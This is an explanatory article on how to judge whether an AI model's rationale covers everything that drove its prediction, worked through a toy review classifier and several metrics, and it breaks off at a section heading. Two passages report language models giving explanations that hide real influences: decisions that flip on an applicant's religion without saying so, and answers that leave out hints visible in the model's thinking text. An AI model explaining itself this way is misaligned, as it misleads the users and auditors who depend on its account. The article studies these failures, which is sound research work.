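# Human evaluation of rationale completeness: how interactive studies could test whether an explanation covers what drove a prediction

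## What a rationale is and what it can leave out

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, as an email filter sorts messages into spam and ordinary mail. Its prediction is the category it outputs for one input, often with a probability. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. The larger ones, including large language models (LLMs), compute each prediction through so many operations that nobody can follow them directly. Researchers in explainable AI try to make such predictions understandable, in part by producing rationales. A rationale is a short explanation of why the model gave a particular prediction for a particular input.

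A rationale is complete if it includes everything that mattered to the prediction. This is hard to check because the reader usually has no other information about the model. Some researchers have suggested interactive evaluation, in which people question the model or change its input to look for influences that the rationale omitted.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Suppose a website sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative with a very simple classifier. A feature, as Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, define it, is a piece of information that a classifier can use to tell its categories apart. Here the features are four words, each either present in the review or absent. Training gave each word a weight: "superb" adds 2 to the score, "generous" adds 1, "Friday" adds 1.5 and "slow" takes away 1. Every review also starts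 from a constant of −1, and all other words count for nothing. The logistic function then turns the score *s* into a probability *p* that the review is positive:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, the dividing line between the two labels, and higher scores push the probability towards 1.

The review "Superb food and generous portions on Friday, though service was slow" contains all four words, so its score is 2 + 1 + 1.5 − 1 − 1 = 2.5. That gives a probability of 0.92, and the classifier labels the review positive.

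A meal is no better for being eaten on a Friday. The weight is an accident of the training data, in which happy customers happened to mention Fridays more often than unhappy ones did. Statisticians call this a spurious correlation. The classifier uses it all the same, as becomes plain when one deletes the words one at a time:

| Word deleted | Score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 | 0.92 |
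| "superb" | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| "Friday" | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| "generous" | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| "slow" | 3.5 | 0.97 |

Suppose the website shows this rationale next to the prediction: "The food was superb and the portions were generous." "Superb" and "generous" did raise the score, but "Friday" raised it more than "generous" did, so the rationale omits a factor that mattered. It also omits "slow," which lowered the score. Whether a rationale for a positive label has to include factors that lowered the score depends on the definition of completeness.

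When a model has only four weights, anyone can work out what the rationale should have contained. Large models have too many weights for this, so researchers have to estimate each word's influence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several families of methods for doing so. One method, used to produce the table above, deletes, masks or replaces individual words and measures the change in the output.

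### Words from the input, or a written statement

The website's rationale is free-text, meaning it is a statement in ordinary language. If the website had instead marked the words "superb" and "generous" in the review, the rationale would be extractive. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations for language tasks, most of them produced by human annotators, illustrates both forms with one example. The task is to decide how two sentences relate. In the first, a white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track; in the second, a white race dog runs around his yard. The correct label is "contradiction". An extractive rationale marks words in the two sentences. The free-text rationale is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", which is background knowledge that neither sentence contains.

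Free text can therefore express reasons that no selection of input words could, and most people find it easier to read, but it is harder to check for omissions. An extractive rationale leaves out exactly the words it doesn't mark, and an experimenter can delete the marked words and run the model again. With free text, somebody first has to decide what the statement covers. If the website's rationale had been "the customer ate well and got plenty of it", it would probably cover "generous", but people could disagree about whether it covers "superb".

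Some systems that produce free-text explanations predict first and then explain the prediction, others generate the explanation first and predict from it, and others generate the two together. When the prediction comes first, a separate step generates an explanation for the finished prediction, and nothing requires that step to draw on whatever produced the prediction.

Human annotators also leave things out. Wiegreffe and Marasović list the criteria that researchers have settled on for extractive rationales. A rationale should be short, coherent and sufficient for the prediction, and a later, stricter criterion is that it should include all the evidence that supports the prediction. The usual instructions to annotators encourage the earlier criteria but neglect this last one. In one of their examples, a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that they will not waste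 any more words on it. An annotator who marks only the two quoted words has done enough to justify the label "negative", but the rest of the sentence also shows that the review is negative. Training or scoring a model against such annotations does little to encourage rationales more complete than the annotators' own.

### Sound, faithful and plausible rationales

A rationale can contain false claims about the model, or it can be accurate but incomplete. Kulesza and colleagues distinguish these faults with two terms borrowed from formal logic. Soundness is how far each part of an explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how far the explanation describes all of the system ("the whole truth").

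Their own experiment, with a program that recommended songs, included an example of each. The program inferred a person's taste from the fifteen listeners most similar to them. Some participants got an explanation that showed only five of the fifteen, which was accurate but incomplete. The program then chose songs by combining the outputs of 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on features such as tempo. Some participants got an explanation based on a single tree with a single test, which the experimenters had trained to imitate the real procedure. That explanation was unsound because the program did not choose songs that way. The website's rationale is incomplete but not unsound. It would have been unsound too if it had included praise for the view from the terrace, because the classifier has no weight for "view" or "terrace".

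Faithfulness is the agreement between a rationale and how the model actually reached its prediction. A rationale can fall short of it by misstating that process or by leaving part of it out. Plausibility, by contrast, is how convincing people find the rationale. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that many researchers conflate the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes as an account of how the program reached its prediction. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the defendant bears the legal consequences of a process the judge has misunderstood. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst outcome of all.

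In the restaurant case, the more convincing rationale is the less complete one. "The food was superb and the portions were generous" sounds like a good reason to call a review positive. Adding "and it was a Friday" makes the rationale more complete but also makes it sound like a mistake. People who rate rationales by how convincing they are would tend to prefer the version that hides the defect. Sun similarly notes that language models' persuasive but unfaithful explanations can obscure spurious correlations.

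### The reader does not see the omission

Someone who reads the website's rationale can't tell that "Friday" is missing, because the sentence has no visible gap. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. People do form impressions of completeness, but they can form them from the explanation alone. *How people detect incomplete explanations* proposes that an explanation seems complete when a reader can fit it into a single mental picture of causes and effects. The website's rationale would easily meet that condition.

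The review "Generous portions on Friday, though service was slow" scores 0.5, which gives it a 0.62 probability of being positive and a positive label. Changing "Friday" to "Tuesday" lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 0.27, so the label becomes negative. A restaurant owner who had seen only rationales about food and portions could not explain the difference, because those rationales leave out the day.

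Real models behave in similar ways. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The method produces two versions of each application that differ in one attribute, compares the decisions, and checks whether the model's written reasoning ever cites that attribute as a reason. In one pair of loan applications, only a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation differed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its written reasoning focused on the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but it described the ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. It did not cite religion as a reason in either case.

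A single reversal like that could be chance. The results across 2,500 applications are better evidence. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses in which the decision had flipped. The effect is small, and another language model checked what the reasoning cited. As in the restaurant case, a loan officer who read one of the responses that didn't cite religion would have seen true financial details but not the influence of religion on the decision.

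Models' answers also often seem to leave out information that appears in their working. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) tested twelve language models that generate "thinking" text before the answer the user sees. The models received exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these cases, the thinking text contained words related to the hint but the visible answer did not, and this share ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. In a further 11.8% of cases, neither text contained such words.

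These percentages are rough. Young searched for keywords, and some of them ("source", "pattern", "evaluation") could easily appear in a long text for other reasons, while the search would miss a paraphrase of the hint. A model might also have picked some of those wrong answers without any hint. Even if the true figure were much lower, users would often get an answer that omits something that influenced it.

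Any usable rationale leaves out nearly everything about how the model works. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that publishing every parameter and operation of a neural network would explain it completely. For ResNet, a widely used image classifier, that means some 50 million learned parameters and 10 billion operations for a single picture, which is more than anyone could read. The omissions worth finding are therefore those that would change what a reader expects the model to do. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limits they cannot understand.

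### Where the question comes from

In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) surveyed how their field judged explanations and listed the neglect of completeness among the limitations. Users could not learn from existing evaluations whether they had received the full explanation or whether a better one was possible. Yang, Du and Hu sort the existing methods by three properties, which are how well an explanation generalises, its fidelity to the system (roughly, faithfulness) and its persuasibility, meaning its usefulness and intelligibility to people. They also argue that there is rarely a correct explanation to compare against, partly because people want different things from one. The engineer of a self-driving car may want every detail, while its driver needs something short.

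The standard test of fidelity in their survey shows how that could happen. The experimenter removes the parts of the input that the explanation cites and measures how much the prediction changes. A large change counts in the explanation's favour. Removing "superb" and "generous" from the restaurant review lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.38, enough to turn the label negative. The website's rationale therefore does very well on this test, even though the experimenter never removes "Friday" and so doesn't measure its effect.

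More recently, *Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning Completeness in Large Language Models* (Patil, October 2025) proposed RACE, an automatic metric that checks a language model's rationales for the words that carry most weight in a simpler, transparent model. The paper lists "interactive human evaluations of rationale completeness" as future work but doesn't describe what one would involve. In the restaurant example, such an evaluation could let a reader delete "Friday" from the review and watch the probability fall to 0.73. The reader would then discover the omission without a prepared list of influential words, but only if they thought to try that word.

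## Why completeness is hard to define

Researchers have proposed several tests of completeness that measure different properties under similar names, and a rationale can have one of these properties without the rest. For example, the rationale "The food was superb and the portions were generous" seems incomplete because it leaves out "Friday" and "slow". It does well on some of the tests, however, and fails another for a reason unrelated to "Friday".

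### Contributions that add up

The most exact definition belongs to attribution methods, which give every feature of an input a number for its contribution to the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan and colleagues proposed axioms that such a method should satisfy. The one they named completeness compares the input *x* with a baseline *x′*, a reference input that is supposed to carry no information, such as an all-black image. The attributions *A* must add up to the difference between the model's outputs *F* for the two:

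A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

For the restaurant review, the obvious baseline is a review that contains none of the four words. That baseline scores −1, the constant, and the full review scores 2.5, so the attributions have to add up to the difference, 3.5. The weights of the four words meet this requirement, since 2 + 1 + 1.5 − 1 = 3.5.

Making the effects add up is harder when *F* is the probability, because the logistic function squeezes high scores together. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability by 0.30, deleting "Friday" by 0.19 and deleting "generous" by 0.11, while deleting "slow" raises it by 0.05. These effects sum to 0.55, but the review's probability is 0.66 above the baseline's. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, removes this discrepancy by moving from the baseline to the input in small steps and adding up each feature's effect along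 the way. It attributes 0.37 to "superb", 0.28 to "Friday", 0.19 to "generous" and −0.19 to "slow", which sum to 0.66. (Differences here and below come from unrounded probabilities, so a few look off by 0.01.)

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes attributions that satisfy the axiom as a complete account of the change in output. This applies to the full list of attributions, but a rationale normally shows only a few of them, and their total is a poor guide to what it omits. The website's rationale shows "superb" and "generous", which account for 3 of the 3.5 points. It omits "Friday" (+1.5) and "slow" (-1), which add up to only 0.5, so it seems to be missing less than it is. Such cancellation is one reason to treat positive and negative contributions separately, as a version of the attribution method DeepLIFT does. According to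 *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), this lets DeepLIFT identify dependencies that other methods miss.

A correct total also does not mean that each word was credited correctly. One could attribute all 3.5 points to "food", which has zero weight, and the sum would still be right. A separate axiom, called dummy, rules this out by requiring zero attribution for any feature that has no effect.

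### Deleting the rationale, or everything else

Most researchers who study extractive rationales use two measures from a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, which collects seven language datasets with rationales that people marked. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for the input *x*, let *r* be the words of the rationale, and let *x*∖*r* be the input without them. Then:

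comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness expresses the removal test from Yang, Du and Hu's survey as a formula, and a high value is again good for the rationale. Despite the name, a low sufficiency value is also good, because it means the model is nearly as confident with the rationale's words alone as with the full input.

For the website's rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.38 ≈ 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. ERASER sets no pass mark, but DeYoung and colleagues compare their results with those for randomly chosen words. Two words picked at random from the four weighted ones would have an average comprehensiveness of 0.30. By that comparison the website's rationale is good, and neither score reveals that "Friday" is missing.

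Other choices of words give stranger results:

| Words in the rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Weighted words left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb, generous | 0.55 | 0.04 | Friday, slow |
| superb, Friday | 0.66 | 0.00 | generous, slow |
| superb, generous, Friday | 0.80 | −0.05 | slow |
| all four | 0.66 | 0.00 | none |

The rationale that leaves out only "slow" gets the best scores on both measures, and adding "slow" makes both scores worse. The rationale with all four words scores the same as "superb, Friday" because the two words missing from the shorter rationale have weights of 1 and −1, which cancel out. DeYoung and colleagues introduce comprehensiveness as a measure of whether the rationale selected all the features needed for the prediction. However, the formula measures how much net support for the label is lost when the rationale is removed, which is different whenever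 some words count against the label.

DeYoung and colleagues do not claim that their measures are the best ones, and they call the measurement of faithfulness an open question. Comparing explanations with human rationales does not settle it either. On their film reviews, a model's attention weights (numbers inside the network for how heavily it draws on each word) matched the human rationales better than LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of the input. Attention scored 0.417 and LIME scored 0.280. On comprehensiveness, LIME scored higher, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention.

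### What the reader does not yet know

A philosophical tradition treats an explanation as an answer to somebody's question, so that what it has to contain depends on who is asking. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, turned this into a formal definition. It starts from the set of situations that a person considers possible, in all of which the outcome to be explained has happened. A fact explains the outcome if it meets three conditions:

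- in every one of those situations where the fact holds, it is enough to cause the outcome;
- no part of the fact would do the job alone;
- the person does not already know whether the fact is true.

Halpern and Pearl illustrate the difference between complete and partial explanations with Victoria, who has a suntan. She might have got it on holiday in the Canary Islands or at a tanning salon. "She went to the Canary Islands" is only a partial explanation, because the weather there may have been bad and the tan may have come from the salon. "She went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny" is complete. They measure the goodness of a partial explanation as the probability that it works as an explanation, given that it is true. If the chance of sun, given her tan and her trip, is 0.9, the partial explanation has a goodness of 0.9, compared with 1 for a complete explanation.

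Suppose the restaurant's owner knows the four weights and that the classifier labelled the review positive. The owner also knows that the review praised the generous portions and complained of slow service, which together with the constant give a score of −1. The review must therefore have contained "superb", "Friday" or both. "It contained 'superb'" is then a complete explanation for this owner, with a goodness of 1, and adding "Friday" would break the rule against surplus parts. So an explanation can be complete in Halpern and Pearl's sense and still omit a word that raised the review's score. Under their definition, the reader learns enough to see why the outcome had to happen, but not necessarily everything that contributed to it.

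### Grounds that the decision requires

In some settings, a written rule specifies what a decision must rest on, and one can check an explanation against that rule. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, test language models this way as they apply policies, contracts, administrative regulations and the rules for basketball transactions. They call the stated support for a decision its warrant. Each case has a reference warrant, hidden from the model, which lists the judgments the rules require, the evidence for them and how they combine.

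A response is complete if it passes five checks against at least one reference warrant. It must use the right rules, state every required judgment correctly, support those judgments with evidence, combine them as the rules prescribe and reach the right decision. In one example, two responses correctly reject a claim. The incomplete one cites a missed deadline but overlooks a valid waiver of that deadline, while the complete one mentions the waiver and rejects the claim as not covered by the policy.

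Zhao and colleagues collected 86,784 responses from six models. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete warrants, and the figure ranged from 24.8% to 76.7% across models. One program extracted the claims from each response, and another compared them with the reference. The average is probably somewhat too high, because when people reviewed 360 responses, these automatic labels recognised only 78.5% of the warrants that the reviewers considered complete. Even after correcting for this, a large share of the correct answers would still have incomplete warrants. Without the reference, the best of seventeen existing evaluator models ranked a complete warrant above an incomplete one only 57.69% of the time when both answers were correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

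A website could write a rule for restaurant reviews too, for example that a label must take account of the food, the portions and the service. The rationale about superb food and generous portions would fail because it ignores the service, but would pass if "though service was slow" were added. "Friday" would never count as an omission, since nobody would put the day of the week in the rule. Such a rule lists what ought to drive the decision. Zhao and colleagues themselves distinguish stated support from the factors that causally influenced a prediction, and a model's rationale could include every required ground even if the model made the decision for some other reason.

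A weaker standard is that a reader should be able to reach the answer from the stated reasoning without working much out for themselves. Zhao and colleagues credit Emmons and colleagues (2025) with a test of this kind for the reasoning that language models write before they answer, but deliberately set a stricter standard in their own benchmark. The website's rationale easily meets the weaker standard, since anyone told that the food was superb and the portions were generous would guess that the review is positive. "The customer loved it" would meet it equally well, even though it mentions none of the four words.

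### When either of two words is enough

In the restaurant review, no single deletion changes the label, so someone who counted only label changes would conclude that no word mattered. But deleting "superb" and "Friday" together lowers the probability to 0.27 and turns the label negative.

A slightly different classifier makes the problem worse. Suppose its probability of "positive" starts at 0.20, rises by 0.65 if the review contains "superb" or "excellent" or both, and rises by another 0.10 if it contains "generous". The review "Superb food, excellent service, generous portions" gets 0.95. Deleting only "superb" or only "excellent" changes nothing, because the other word still adds the 0.65. Deleting "generous" lowers the probability by 0.10. A test that deletes one word at a time would therefore identify only "generous" as important, even though deleting "superb" and "excellent" together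 would lower the probability by 0.65.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency now rank the two rationales differently. Comprehensiveness, where higher is better, is 0 for "superb" alone and 0.10 for "generous" alone, so "generous" ranks first. Sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.10 for "superb" and 0.65 for "generous", so "superb" ranks first. In the original classifier, the two measures always rank rationales alike because the effects add, so the larger the rationale's effect, the smaller the effect of the rest of the review.

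Halpern and Pearl describe a similar case in which two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn the whole forest down. The forest would have burned without the first arsonist, yet he is surely a cause of the fire. Their definition handles this by allowing something else to be changed before testing for a cause. If the second match had not fallen, the first would have made the difference, so the first is a cause. The second is a cause by the same argument. Each arsonist alone is also a complete explanation of the fire. The same procedure works on text. Once "excellent" has been deleted, deleting "superb" lowers the probability by 0.65.

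Attribution methods have to divide the credit instead. Shapley values, a common choice, add the features one by one in every possible order and average each feature's effect. Whichever of "superb" and "excellent" comes first gets the whole 0.65, and each comes first in half the orders, so each averages 0.325. With 0.10 for "generous", the scores satisfy the completeness axiom because they sum to 0.75, which equals the rise in probability from 0.20 to 0.95.

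The opposite pattern, in which a factor matters only in combination with another, also causes trouble. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of a bank's model that predicts default and refuses a loan. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Past missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice that gives the top two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

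No test that checks one factor at a time handles both patterns. Deleting features in pairs would catch "superb" and "excellent", but would require more tests. A 20-word review has 190 pairs of words and over a million possible groups.

### Choices that a definition leaves open

Even with deletion as the test, researchers would have to decide how large an effect must be to count. If deleting a word has to change the restaurant review's probability by at least 0.15, only "superb" and "Friday" qualify, and the website's rationale covers one of the two. At 0.10, "generous" also qualifies, and the rationale covers two of three. At 0.04, "slow" qualifies too, and the rationale covers two of four. The same word can also pass in one review and fail in another. Deleting "Friday" changes the probability by 0.19 in the full review but by 0.35 in the shorter one about generous portions and slow service,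 where the score is closer to the dividing line. DeYoung and colleagues also need a cut-off when a method scores every word without selecting any. They take the top *k* words as the rationale, with *k* set to the average length of human rationales for that dataset. In a second version, they average the result over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, which avoids a single cut-off but no longer evaluates any one rationale.

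A factor's effect is always measured against some other input, the baseline, and the choice of baseline can reduce that effect to zero. If the baseline for the restaurant review already mentions Friday, the baseline's score is 0.5, the difference to explain is 2 instead of 3.5, and "Friday" gets no credit. That baseline would be reasonable for a restaurant that opens only on Fridays. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) describes DeepLIFT's reference value as a typical uninformative one that the user chooses, and DeepLIFT's developers left open how to compute a good one from data. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that with several randomly drawn baselines, the attributions have to add up to the output minus the average output for the baselines. For text, deleting a word can also produce a sentence unlike anything the model saw in training, and a change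 in the output may reflect the oddness of the sentence more than the loss of the word.

The definitions also differ on factors that counted against the prediction. Attributions include "slow" with a negative score. A rationale that includes it scores lower on comprehensiveness, as the table above shows, and Halpern and Pearl would not list it among the causes of a positive label. RGDT-Bench requires such facts when the rules make them relevant, as with the waiver in the rejected claim, which favoured the claimant. A restaurant owner would probably want to know about "slow", since it is the only one of the four words that suggests something to fix.

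A rationale can also describe factors at different levels of detail. Instead of four words, one could list three topics: the food and portions (worth 3), the timing (1.5) and the service (−1). The website's rationale covers two of the four words but one of the three topics. Coarse descriptions can also be uninformative. Halpern and Pearl discuss a television that sometimes shows no picture for no known reason. Naming the unknown reason and adding it to the model turns it into an explanation, though nobody has learned anything. Similarly, adding "other wording in the review" to a rationale would cover everything it had left out.

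Finally, a reader may already know part of the explanation. Halpern and Pearl borrow the example of Mr Johansson, who worked for years in asbestos manufacturing and has lung cancer. Someone who knows his job needs to hear that asbestos fibres cause lung cancer, while someone who knows about asbestos needs to hear about his job. The website's visitors are like the person who knows his job. They can see that the review says "Friday", but they don't know that the classifier treats the word as praise, and a rationale that only quoted the word would not tell them.

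### Short explanations and audits

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed over 250 social science publications on explanation and concluded that people rarely, if ever, expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of a sometimes infinite number, depending on the contrast they have in mind (why this happened instead of that) and what they think the listener believes. On this view, a rationale that listed every factor would be a bad explanation.

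Language models seem to have learned to explain selectively. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) had three people examine GPT-4's answers to 200 instructions. At least two of the three found an explanation in 137 of the answers. They judged 61 of these explanations to be selective according to the paper's text, or 79 according to its table. Selectivity was common in answers that gave facts or lists and rare in mathematics, where an explanation can go through every step. The raters were asked whether an explanation "lists contributing factors", but they had no way to know which factors GPT-4 had used. They could therefore recognize a selective style but could not tell whether an explanation had left out a factor that GPT-4 used.

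According to Kunz and Kuhlmann, an explanation often has to be selective for people to understand it. Their example is the advice to eat less beef to help the climate. In most conversations, methane from cattle is a good enough reason, and the electricity for the cattle fences is not worth mentioning. They also warn that leaving out harmful factors, such as biased ones, is unsafe because it makes the model look unbiased.

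Rationales have two different uses, as that warning suggests. A customer glancing at a review label wants a sentence, and two words out of four may be enough. An auditor wants to know whether the classifier relies on anything it shouldn't, so "Friday" is the most important word in the review, however well the rationale reads. Selecting causes to suit a listener is reasonable only if the speaker knows the other causes and judges them dispensable, and nobody has made that judgment for a generated rationale. Human habits of selection would not excuse the omission either. Kunz and Kuhlmann report that people tend to prioritize causes that are surprising or immoral. It is surprising that a classifier rewards Fridays, so a person who knew how it worked would probably mention that first.

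Under US credit law, an explanation can be both short and complete. A lender that refuses an application must state its "principal reasons", but it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the official interpretation that Shanklin and colleagues quote, "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded". The notice can leave out minor factors and still be complete, so the difficulty is deciding which factors are principal.

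### One definition, or a declared one

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no general definition will settle such questions. They rewrite eight published tests of faithfulness as three decisions each: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the model's output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They think the tests disagree because the same explanation can be read as different claims. Highlighting "superb" could mean that the prediction depends on the word, which comprehensiveness measures, or that the word is enough to support the prediction, which sufficiency measures. One of these claims about the model's behaviour can be true while the other is false, as in the review that contained both "superb" and "excellent". More careful measurement would not make the two tests agree, so evaluators have to ask what the explanation is for.

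Their case study examined a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice. The notice should show applicants where they fell short, which is a good reason to compare them with people who only just qualified. But this purpose does not settle how to treat factors that act jointly. The bank's Shapley values can hide the correction that would help an applicant most, but testing each factor alone would miss a penalty that either of two factors is enough to trigger.

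The argument is limited because Shanklin and colleagues cover only attributions and extractive rationales, and only tests that compare the model's outputs for different inputs. They found that the tests share a standard because they chose only tests of the model's behaviour. Definitions of completeness do not all share a standard. RGDT-Bench checks a response against the rules, and the test of whether a reader can reach the answer depends on the reader. Neither would expose a spurious correlation like the one for "Friday", so they are the wrong definitions for that purpose, though they may be useful for others.

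What remains is to state the choices openly. In the sense used from here on, completeness is relative to a declared list of factors, each with a tested effect above a declared threshold:

completeness = number of listed factors that the rationale includes ÷ number of listed factors

A factor's effect is how much the model's output changes, in either direction, when we change that factor in the input. Anyone using this measure has to state what changes they made, how finely they divided the input into factors, and what threshold they used. Words that can substitute for each other, such as "superb" and "excellent", have to be tested together and listed as one factor. Lexical coverage, the measure in Patil's RACE, has a similar form but takes its list from another model's weights, without testing effects on the model that made the prediction.

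Suppose we test the restaurant review by deleting one word at a time and listing each word whose deletion changes the probability by at least 0.10. The list is then "superb", "Friday" and "generous". The website's rationale omits "Friday", so its completeness is two thirds. If nobody had thought to delete "Friday", the word would not have been on the list, and the same rationale would have scored 1.

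## Metrics that count the influential words a rationale mentions

Listing the factors that drove a large model's prediction takes many runs of the model. Patil's metric, RACE (Reasoning Alignment for Completeness of Explanations), avoids these runs by taking its list from a second, much simpler model.

### How RACE calculates coverage

Patil gives a text to the language model DeepSeek-R1 and asks for a label and a free-text rationale. The reference model is a logistic regression trained on the same dataset. Like the restaurant website's classifier, it has a weight for each word and adds up the weights to get a score. It also accounts for how often a word occurs, discounts words that appear in many texts, and has weights for two-word phrases. It ignores very common words such as "the".

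For each text, RACE selects the five words or phrases that most influence the reference model's predicted label. Positive weights indicate support for the label and negative weights indicate evidence against it. A program then searches the rationale for each word or phrase using one of three matching rules. The lemma rule reduces words to their dictionary forms, so "portion" matches "portions". The exact rule requires an identical string. The edit-distance rule allows a few added, missing or changed characters.

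Coverage is the share of the words that the program finds. If *T* is the set of supporting words, or the set of contradicting words, and *m*(*f*) is 1 when the rule finds the word *f* in the rationale and 0 when it doesn't, then:

coverage(T) = (1 / |T|) × Σ m(f), summed over every f in T

In the restaurant review, "superb", "Friday" and "generous" support the positive label and "slow" contradicts it. Three possible rationales get very different scores:

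| Rationale | Supporting words found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| "The food was superb and the portions were generous." | superb, generous | 2/3 |
| "The meal was excellent and the helpings large." | none | 0/3 |
| "The food was superb and the portions were generous. That it was a Friday made no difference." | superb, generous, Friday | 3/3 |

The program only checks whether a word is there, so the rationale about excellent food and large helpings scores zero, even though it means much the same as the one about superb food and generous portions. The rationale that mentions Friday gets a perfect score for a false statement. Friday did make a difference, and a reader who believed the rationale would be worse off than one who had never heard about the day.

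None of the three rationales mentions "slow", so their coverage of contradicting words is zero. Adding "though service was slow" to any of them would raise its coverage to one, and would also make it more complete if the threshold were low enough to count "slow" as a factor. However, Patil treats high coverage of contradicting words mainly as a warning sign, because it tends to accompany wrong predictions.

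### Results on four datasets

Patil ran DeepSeek-R1 on four public datasets. Wiki Ontology has descriptions to sort into 15 classes such as "album" and "company", AG News has news stories in four categories, IMDB has positive and negative film reviews, and GoEmotions has texts labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. These are the average coverages under the edit-distance rule, separately for predictions that agreed with the dataset's label and predictions that did not:

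| Dataset | Supporting words, correct predictions | Supporting words, wrong predictions | Contradicting words, correct predictions | Contradicting words, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki Ontology | 0.613 | 0.340 | 0.134 | 0.220 |
| AG News | 0.581 | 0.522 | 0.173 | 0.278 |
| IMDB | 0.376 | 0.257 | 0.182 | 0.226 |
| GoEmotions | 0.444 | 0.416 | 0.441 | 0.388 |

On the first three datasets, rationales for correct predictions mention more of the supporting words and fewer of the contradicting ones than rationales for incorrect predictions do. On GoEmotions, rationales mention contradicting words more often when the prediction is correct, under all three matching rules (0.251 against 0.249 with lemmas, and 0.374 against 0.353 with exact strings). Patil describes the asymmetry in the first three datasets as consistent and robust across tasks, although GoEmotions does not fit it.

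To see how far chance could explain the differences, the paper uses the bootstrap, which recalculates each difference on many random resamples of the data and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It gives these ranges for the lemma and exact rules only. For lemmas, the differences between correct and wrong predictions are:

| Dataset | Supporting words | Contradicting words |
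|---|---|---|
| Wiki Ontology | 0.213 (0.143 to 0.280) | −0.090 (−0.175 to −0.013) |
| AG News | 0.062 (0.047 to 0.077) | −0.092 (−0.107 to −0.078) |
| IMDB | 0.031 (0.019 to 0.042) | −0.016 (−0.027 to −0.006) |
| GoEmotions | 0.016 (−0.021 to 0.053) | 0.002 (−0.028 to 0.033) |

Both GoEmotions ranges include zero, so the dataset shows no asymmetry under this rule. Under the exact rule, only its range for supporting words excludes zero (a difference of 0.067, with a range from 0.028 to 0.106). The IMDB difference is probably real but small. If a review had three supporting words, a difference of 0.031 would mean about one more word mentioned in every eleven rationales.

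The p-values beside these ranges cannot be right. A 95% range that excludes zero normally goes with a p-value below about 0.05, but the paper reports 0.992 for supporting words on AG News. Most of the other entries are also close to 0.99. The column can't be showing 1 minus the p-value either, because the AG News difference is about eight standard errors from zero, which would make its entry indistinguishable from 1. The ranges agree with the reported averages, so they are more reliable than the p-values.

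On IMDB, coverage of supporting words in correct predictions is 0.227 when words are matched by lemma (dictionary form) and 0.368 when they are matched as exact strings. Patil takes the higher figures for exact matching as a sign that rationales reuse the input's words instead of paraphrasing them. But lemma matching should catch every exact match as well as other forms of the same word, so its coverage should never be lower. The two rules must differ in some other way. For example, the exact rule might find "art" inside "party".

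The paper also credits the edit-distance rule with finding paraphrases, since it raises coverage on Wiki Ontology from 0.520 to 0.613. But the rule only detects similar spellings. It can match "superb" with "superbly", which is two letters longer, but not with "excellent", which has almost no letters in the same places. It can also produce false matches. "Show" differs from "slow" by a single letter, so a rule that tolerates one changed character would count "the reviewer's words show delight" as a mention of the slow service. Without checking the matches by hand, nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from variants of the right word and how much from false matches.

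### A list from another model

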